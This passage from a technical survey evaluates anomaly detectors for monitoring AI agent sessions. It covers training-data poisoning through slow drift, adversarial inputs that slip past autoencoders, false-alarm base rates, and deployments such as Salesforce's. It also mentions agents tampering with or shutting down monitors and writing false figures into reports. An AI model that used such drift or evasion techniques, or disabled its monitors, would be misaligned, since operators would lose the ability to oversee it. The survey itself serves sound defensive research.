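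The same could happen to the document agent. Its detector raises an alarm when reads and writes differ by three or more from their usual balance. Suppose a compromised tool makes the agent read one more file per session each month, and the operator retrains monthly. Each month's sessions differ from the latest baseline by only one read, which gives an error of 0.25. After a year the agent reads 12 extra files in every session and the detector has never raised an alarm. A copy of the original detector would have raised an alarm in the third month, when the error reached 2.25.

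Kloft and Laskov worked out how far an attacker can push a simpler detector, which flags any record more than a distance r from the mean of recent data. To enter the training data, an attacker's record must lie within r of the current mean. If such records make up a share ν of the new data, they pull the mean outward with a strength of at most νr. Once the mean has moved a distance D, normal records pull it back with an average strength of (1 − ν)D. The two balance at

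D = r ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the mean by only about 0.05r on average, however long the attack lasts. With half the data the limit is r, and with all of it there is no limit. The result assumes that normal records continue to enter the training data, which they would stop doing if the mean drifted too far. To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov propose restoring a safe earlier version and pausing updates whenever false alarms exceed a set rate. If that rate is 1%, the limit for an attacker with 5% of the data rises to about 0.06r.

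This bound doesn't apply to an autoencoder, which doesn't measure distance from a single mean, but the attacker's success probably still depends on their share of the training data. *Facade* (2024) tested this on an insider-threat detector that isn't an autoencoder, by adding copies of simulated attack events to the training data. With up to four copies of each event, someone who reviewed only the 1 in 100,000 events ranked most suspicious would still have found part of the attack. With 256 or more copies, the detector did worse than chance at ranking the attack events.

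The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of an older detector, trained on data the operator trusts, and run it beside the current one. If the current detector accepts a session that the frozen one flags, that is a sign of drift, which a person can review before approving the next baseline. This works only if the operator protects the frozen copy from changes and its training data was clean.

Frozen detectors go out of date at different rates. In *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026), the false positive rate of a frozen model and threshold rose from 5% to only 6.1% and 7.1% on two drifting datasets. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a malware detector over 14 months. In the last two months, the frozen version caught 96.2% of malware, compared with 99.5% for a version retrained monthly. A threshold meant to give 0.1% false positives gave 0.62% in one month,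 but the AUROC never fell below 0.9986, so an operator who watched only the AUROC would have missed the change.

Retraining on everything is risky even without an attacker. *CAShift* (2025) studied autoencoders on cloud logs after changes in applications, software versions and system architecture. Retraining produced the best results in every case, but a plain autoencoder tended to do worse when retrained on all the available data than on a selection of it. However, elShehaby and Matrawy found that continuous retraining can weaken attacks fitted to an earlier version of a detector. An operator can get this benefit and still keep a frozen copy of the detector.

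Telling whether drift is malicious is harder than detecting it. If users start asking the document agent to consult more sources, its reads will rise just as they did with the compromised tool. *MCPShield* (2026) has a language model compare a tool server's recent behaviour with a baseline period and score the drift from 1 to 5. It looks for signals such as new network domains and reads of sensitive files, and does not treat change alone as malicious. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) still lists how to distinguish legitimate adaptation from adversarial drift as an open question.

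A written description of the agent's purpose can serve as another fixed reference, because it is not learned from the log and gradual changes in the log cannot shift it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) compares completed sessions with such a description and reports an AUROC of 0.949, against 0.843 from the sessions alone. However, precision was 76%, so about a quarter of the alarms in the test were false.

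### Training against fitted inputs

Defenders can also train an autoencoder to withstand small deliberate changes. Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, did this by finding, for each normal record x, the small change δ that moves its bottleneck values furthest. With g as the encoder and f as the decoder, training then minimises

|x − f(g(x + δ))|² + γ |g(x + δ) − g(x)|²

The first term trains the network to return the unaltered record, and the second keeps the bottleneck values steady. Salehi and colleagues set γ to 0.1. On ordinary images of digits, their network's mean AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.959 for the same network trained with random noise. When 8 was the normal digit and the test images had fitted changes, the AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.56 for a rival method. Doubling the size of the changes lowered the scores to 0.76 and 0.17.

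However, Salehi and colleagues altered only the normal test images, so they measured resistance to false alarms rather than to missed attacks. When Lo and colleagues altered both normal and anomalous images, the same method's AUROC fell to 0.133. Their own defence rebuilds the bottleneck from a few patterns learned from normal data. They combined it with adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to mislead it.

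| Data | Ordinary test | Fitted changes, no defence | Adversarial training alone | Defence by Lo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.706 |
| Clothing | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.613 |
| Animals and vehicles | 0.550 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.246 |
| Industrial products | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.243 |

The defence helps on all four datasets, but on the two harder ones the detector remains far worse than chance. Newer work on images has improved detection under attack but has not solved the problem. *PatchGuard* (2025) reports gains in detection under attack of up to 53.2% on average, and finds that earlier detectors stay vulnerable even after adversarial training. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) raised the AUROC under attack from 0.21–0.25 to 0.52–0.62 on one set of product images. The same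 defended detectors scored 0.86–0.91 on unattacked images.

Results on network traffic look much better. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), adversarial training raised the detection rate of a combined system that includes an autoencoder from 77.8% to 93.0% on one dataset and from 86.2% to 99.97% on another. But according to *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), such training can be sensitive to the type of fitted input it uses, so these rates may not hold for other types.

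In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) added two separate detectors for signs of manipulation. The detectors caught 99.7% and 98.6% of manipulated traffic, with three false alarms between them in about 40,000 clean samples. But the first detector caught only 28% and 24% for two types of attack on one device. Both detectors check a single feature, the one that the known manipulation changes, and the tests assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detectors. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker who knew about them could evade them more successfully.

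None of these studies used agent logs, where it is not obvious what counts as a small change. Editing just the recipient's address can turn a routine email into a theft. Anyone training an agent detector this way would first have to decide which edits leave a session legitimate.

### Looking for blind spots before deployment

Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for low-error regions. This search addresses the minimum error over F, which an average test score can't estimate. For an agent, a sensible search starts from real sessions, changes whole tool calls, and keeps only records the agent could produce. Someone who knows the agent's permissions then has to judge which of the accepted records would be harmful.

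If the search finds a harmful record that passes, the designer can add a feature, retrain the network or write a rule that blocks the record. A search that finds none does not prove that none exists, because it covers only some of the possible records. Retraining can move the blind spots, so the operator needs to repeat the search for every new version. The results list the detector's weaknesses, so they need the same protection as the detector.

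### Rules and records outside the agent's control

Some protections, such as fixed limits on the number of reads, don't depend on a learned boundary. The session with 500 reads and 500 writes has zero reconstruction error, but a limit of 50 reads would stop it after the 50th. The limit should also cover a whole day or week, or an attacker could spread the same theft over ten sessions. These limits reduce the damage but don't prevent it, and they do little against the theft of a single password.

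Fixed permission rules handle that case better. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes rules for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely. One rule stops agents from deleting running services, and the Kubernetes server enforces it even if an agent bypasses its usual tools with a stolen credential. The design also includes spending limits and automatic cut-offs, but the paper reports no measurements of how well any of this works.

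On GPT-5.1, the most vulnerable of the four models, Argus reduced the share of successful attacks from 97.3% to 38.9% and raised no false alarms in 43 benign scenarios. On GLM-5.2, it raised false alarms in 27.9% of those scenarios. Rules based on the user's request can therefore stop many attacks, but they also miss some and can raise false alarms.

The operator also needs records that the agent can't alter, because otherwise the agent could remove the evidence before any detector sees it. Kashyap and colleagues run their monitor under a separate user account, outside the agent's reach. The monitor blocks any controlled operation it can't record, so flooding the log doesn't help an attacker. It detected 50 of 60 test cases with instructions to shut it down, and none of the 60 succeeded.

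Attacks made entirely of permitted operations are outside Argus's guarantees. An agent might, for example, write false figures into a report that the user asked it to edit. An autoencoder will probably miss this attack too, because the session's steps look like ordinary work and it will reconstruct them well. A protected record at least lets someone trace the false figures to their source once a reader notices them.

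## How many false alarms would a working deployment produce?

An autoencoder can also fail when nobody tries to evade it, because nearly every session it scores is normal. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and one of them is an attack. The autoencoder in *AegisUI* caught 73.5% of attacks and flagged 6.5% of benign interface messages. If the company's detector had the same rates on sessions, it would raise about 650 false alarms a day, and about 0.1% of its alarms would be real.

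### The base-rate calculation

Let π be the share of sessions that are attacks, R the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. Bayes' theorem gives the precision:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With π = 0.0001, R = 0.735 and F = 0.065, this is 0.0011. The same formula is easier to use as odds:

odds that an alarm is real = π / (1 − π) × R / F

Here R/F is about 11, so a session that raises an alarm has 11 times the usual odds of being an attack. The usual odds are 1 to 9,999, so the alarm is still almost certainly false. For half the alarms to be real, R/F would have to be 9,999. If the detector still caught 73.5% of attacks, its false positive rate would have to fall from 6.5% to about 0.007%, or one false alarm in 13,600 normal sessions. In practice it would have to fall further, because a stricter threshold also catches fewer attacks. Better recall would help little, since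 catching every attack at the same 6.5% false positive rate would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.11% to 0.15%.

One attack in 10,000 sessions is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Attacks among 10,000 sessions | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 0.7 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 649 | 7 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 644 | 74 | 10% |
| 2,500 | 488 | 1,838 | 79% |

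The last row has the same share of attacks as the *AegisUI* test set, which is why the autoencoder's precision on that test set was 79%. Half the alarms would be real if about one session in 12 were an attack.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for a small network of Unix computers. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions that each affect ten records, so one record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every such record would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach that rate and still catch half the intrusions. The journal version, Axelsson (2000), compares the problem to a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000, where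 someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

### What people do with 650 alarms

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, 650 alarms take 108 hours, or a full day's work for nearly 14 people. A single detector with the rates from *AegisUI* could produce several hundred alerts a day, as many as the Salesforce team responsible for employees, infrastructure and production systems once handled in total.

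Axelsson expected that staff who got 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones would learn to ignore them all, long before they ran out of time to respond. A footnote mentions old advice from physical security to get past an electronic alarm during the day, when the guards are used to it going off for no reason.

*AegisUI* describes a 6.5% false alarm rate as manageable while a detector only logs its alarms, but says that blocking messages would probably cause friction. At 10,000 messages a day, blocking would stop 650 legitimate screens from appearing.

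An operator learns little from the absence of an alarm. At these rates, about one unflagged session in 35,000 is an attack, compared with one in 10,000 of all sessions. Axelsson saw no cause for concern in such figures, but they are low almost entirely because attacks are rare. Even without a detector, an operator could be 99.99% sure that a given session was normal.

False alarms are less of a problem when an attack spans many sessions. Suppose a compromised tool affects all 20 sessions that one agent runs in a day, and the operator investigates an agent only when at least ten of its sessions trigger alarms. If alarms in different sessions were independent, this rule would catch the compromised agent more than 99% of the time and would almost never flag a normal one. But false alarms are probably not independent, because an agent with an unusual job will trigger them day after day. Grouping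 alarms by agent should still help, as long as the operator compares each agent's alarm rate with its usual rate.

### What a percentile fixes in advance

An operator who monitors 10,000 sessions a day and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal errors will get about 500 false alarms a day, whether or not anyone is attacking. Reducing that to one a day requires the 99.99th percentile, which takes a lot of data to estimate. If the threshold is the highest error among n held-out normal sessions, a new normal session exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1), provided the agent's work hasn't changed. The 2,400 benign messages that *AegisUI* used for training could therefore support a false positive rate of about 0.04% at best, or four false alarms a day. A rate of 0.007% takes about 13,600 sessions, and even then the threshold depends on a single session. The tenth-highest error among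 136,000 sessions would give a steadier threshold at the same rate.

The example company collects 136,000 sessions in two weeks, and at one attack a day, about 14 of them are attacks. If those attacks have the highest errors, the tenth-highest error belongs to an attack, and the threshold ends up too high to catch several of the others. Someone therefore has to examine the sessions with the highest errors before setting the threshold. This is feasible for a few dozen sessions, but it depends on the reviewer recognising an unfamiliar attack.

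Setting a separate threshold for each agent is much harder. If the company has 100 agents that each run 100 sessions a day, collecting 136,000 sessions from one agent takes almost four years.

### When normal work changes

A percentile threshold gives the expected false alarm rate only while the distribution of errors on normal sessions stays the same. A new tool can activate a feature that was zero in every training session. A new task combines the same calls in different proportions, and a new language model may write longer or shorter text. In each case the network has to reconstruct input unlike its training data, so errors on legitimate sessions rise.

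After Solomon and colleagues gave their trip-planning agents a weather tool, their detector flagged 89% of normal sessions. If 1% of the example company's sessions began using a tool with the same effect, the company would get 89 false alarms a day from those sessions alone, no matter how strict the threshold had been before.

Smaller changes also raise the false positive rate, and the proportional increase is largest when the threshold is strict. Suppose the errors of normal sessions follow a normal distribution and all rise by half a standard deviation. A false positive rate of 5% becomes 12.6%, two and a half times as high. A rate of 0.007% becomes 0.049%, almost seven times as high, which would take the company from five false alarms a week to five a day.

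Raising the threshold restores the old alarm rate but misses more attacks, because the network still reconstructs the new work badly. Retraining addresses the cause, but may also train the network on an attacker's behaviour. In either case, logging the model version, tool list and agent instructions with every session helps. A jump in alarms that coincides with a new version is probably due to the update, though the update may itself contain a compromised tool.

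Many organisations have yet to establish what is normal for their agents. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security products. Nearly half the security professionals surveyed said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines of agent behaviour, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. Only around one in ten fell in between, which may partly reflect whether an organisation had tried at all. Around half kept baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for people signing in. Respondents were rating their own employers, so the figures measure how confident teams feel rather than how well their detectors work. Abnormal AI also benefits from demand for such monitoring.

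One security chief in the survey described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team may see the network traffic from such an agent without knowing which agent produced it. An agent created for a single job also has no history of its own, so the operator can compare it only with other agents that did similar work.

### Why detectors disappoint outside the laboratory

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) examines why machine learning had succeeded in areas such as product recommendation but was rarely used in working network intrusion detection systems. It gives these reasons: errors have serious consequences, training data are scarce, alarms are hard to interpret, normal traffic varies enormously, and sound evaluation is difficult.

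False alarms in agent monitoring still do more harm than poor book recommendations because they waste analysts' time, but the problem is less severe now that language models can do some of the checking. Training data is scarce mainly for attacks, since companies can collect plenty of their own agents' normal sessions.

Sommer and Paxson noted that a detector finds unusual activity, but an operator needs to know whether that activity is harmful. At best, a reconstruction error shows which features the autoencoder failed to rebuild, not whether the activity is harmful. An agent's log is easier to interpret than network traffic, however, because it often includes the user's request in plain language, which a reviewer can compare with what the agent did.

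Some agents, such as coding agents, vary far more in their normal behaviour than agents with a fixed workflow. Sommer and Paxson advised choosing a narrow, well-defined target, which suggests building a separate detector for each kind of agent. But each detector would then have less data for setting a strict threshold, so an operator may have to pool data from agents that do similar work.

The difficulty of evaluation applies fully here. *AegisUI* cites Sommer and Paxson's warning and describes its own results as a controlled baseline, not a guarantee about deployment. Its synthetic sessions usually contain only one to three messages, so timing features that might help in real use were almost useless in the test.

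### A cheap detector before a slow reviewer

Since no single detector is likely to reach a false positive rate of 0.007%, some operators use a cheap one to select sessions for a slower and more careful review. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's, the rates multiply:

R = R₁R₂, F = F₁F₂

To illustrate, we can combine the autoencoder from *AegisUI* with the language-model judge that Abbasi and colleagues tested. The judge flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 4% of benign ones. The two detectors' rates come from different data, so only the general pattern matters.

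| Design | Attacks caught | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 73.5% | 650 | 0.1% |
| Judge alone | 88% | 400 | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder, then judge | 65% | 26 | 2.4% |

A person could check 26 alarms a day, but the company now misses more than a third of attacks. The autoencoder's threshold should be fairly loose, because the judge never sees the 26.5% of attacks that the autoencoder lets through. There would probably be more than 26 false alarms a day, because the benign sessions that reach the judge are the unusual ones. When Solomon and colleagues had a language model review flagged logs, false alarms fell by only about 60%, which would leave 260 a day here.

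At 10,000 sessions a day, the company could have a judge review everything. At eight seconds a session, that is about 22 hours of processing, which several copies of the judge could share. At 1.8 million items a day, each day of traffic would need 167 days of processing, and a first pass that takes little compute becomes much more attractive.

A Google service of this kind was in private preview in September 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, lightweight statistical and machine-learning detectors first filter the traffic for unusual sessions. A reasoning layer then evaluates those sessions and produces a plain-language explanation of each result, and a further analysis examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The service reads logs and traces separately from the running agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't make an action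 wait for the analysis to finish.

*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) includes an example that shows why the second layer matters. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This may cause no errors and break no explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. Someone copying the catalogue for a competitor could produce the same calls, so a reviewer would need to know who asked and why.

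Google also plans to let customers write their own detectors and test them on past traffic. Such a test can show how many alarms a detector would have raised, but it can measure missed attacks only if the customer knows which past sessions were attacks. Google Cloud gives no false alarm rate or miss rate for the service, and doesn't say whether the first layer includes an autoencoder.

### Fewer than 30 alerts a day

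In March 2026, two Salesforce security data scientists described a much larger deployment in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), a talk about Agentforce, the company's platform for agents that its customers build. According to published notes on the talk, the deployment covers about 1.8 million prompts a day, more than 12,000 active agents and 55,000 customer organisations. The detector reduces this traffic to fewer than 30 alerts a day.

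Salesforce's detector uses records of what each agent did, such as how often it queried a database, what proportion of the data it retrieved and whether it opened fields that agents rarely touch. It doesn't use the prompts, because they are customer data and Salesforce doesn't read them. The detector measures how far a session departs from the history of the user, the agent and the organisation, and combines the three measurements. Rittinghouse and Huang found that comparing an agent with its own history within an organisation raised far fewer false alarms than comparing users alone, because agents are more predictable than people.

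The method uses a simple distance from normal, not an autoencoder. The team gave up some possible accuracy so that a language model could explain each alert faithfully. They also dropped a score for the complexity of database queries. They had expected thieves to write complex queries, but agents write the queries on this platform, so the score mostly reflected the agent's design. Counts of calls and access to sensitive data worked better. An autoencoder given the complexity score would probably have had the same problem, since it does not distinguish unusual features that matter for security from those that don't.

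New agents produce extra alerts for about 14 days while the detector learns their normal behavior, so the team advises warning analysts in advance. Results arrive 12 to 24 hours after a session, so an attacker could finish long before anyone sees them. Salesforce also warns customers that some anomaly events in another of its products, Threat Detection, can take hours to arrive, and it recommends fixed rules for blocking actions in real time.

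Thirty alerts from 1.8 million prompts is one alert per 60,000 prompts. A detector that picked 30 prompts at random would have the same rate, so the alert count doesn't measure detection without a miss rate. The team also tunes the detector towards a desired number of alerts, so the low count is partly a choice. If Agentforce had 100 separate attacks a day and each alert could reveal only one, the detector would catch at most 30% of them. If it had one attack a day, we couldn't tell from the alert count whether the detector caught it.

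The team was still working on scoring past alerts as right or wrong, which would give the detector's precision. It also planned to have a red team attack the platform in a controlled environment and to tune the detector on those attacks. To estimate the miss rate fairly, the team would need to exclude some of the attacks from tuning.

### Comparing detectors under a cap on false escalations

An operator with a fixed number of analysts may care less about AUROC than about how many of the alerts sent for review are false alarms. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) compared three detectors on this basis. They used 74,909 security alerts from a telecommunications company, each with an analyst's verdict, and allowed at most 10% of the alerts sent for review to be benign. The alerts came from ordinary security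 systems, not agent logs.

Each alert had seven simple features, such as its category and the time of day. Many alerts were identical on all seven, leaving only 503 distinct patterns, so Ghifiardi and Rachman ranked patterns instead of single alerts. The table shows how each detector did with its 32 highest-ranked patterns, and how many patterns it could select before exceeding the cap.

| Detector | Benign share in the top 32 patterns | Patterns selected within the 10% cap |
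|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0% | about 299 |
| Autoencoder | 0.7% | about 85 |
| Isolation forest | 4.1% | about 55 |

The reinforcement-learning system learned from rewards based on past alerts and used 128 numbers per alert instead of the seven features. The autoencoder trained only on benign alerts. Its narrowest layer had eight units for an input of seven numbers, so it did not have to compress its input. The autoencoder and the isolation forest shared none of their top 32 patterns. An operator could run both to cover more kinds of threat, but would have to divide the analysts' time between them.

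The benign share of 0.7% would be much higher in a deployment where threats are rarer, because half of these alerts were real threats before any detector ranked them. The autoencoder's selection improved the odds that an alert was a real threat by a factor of about 140. If only one alert in 10,000 were a threat, the same improvement would make about 1.4% of the selected alerts real.

Most of the success also came from one feature, the category that the company's security software had already assigned. That feature alone matched the analysts' verdicts with an AUROC of 0.995. Without it, the benign share of the autoencoder's top 32 patterns rose from 0.7% to 87%. When the autoencoder used the 128 numbers instead of the seven features, its AUROC was 0.504, which adds to the doubts about training a detector on long embeddings of agent logs.

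Ghifiardi and Rachman then applied the trained detectors to a government health agency that used different security software. The autoencoder's AUROC fell to 0.473, slightly worse than chance. Several features had no real equivalent in the agency's records, so the test mostly shows the effect of the same column meaning something different in a new organisation.

The cap limits wasted reviews but not missed threats. Of the autoencoder's 10,487 highest-scoring alerts, 86% were threats, but these made up only about a quarter of the 37,205 threats in the data.
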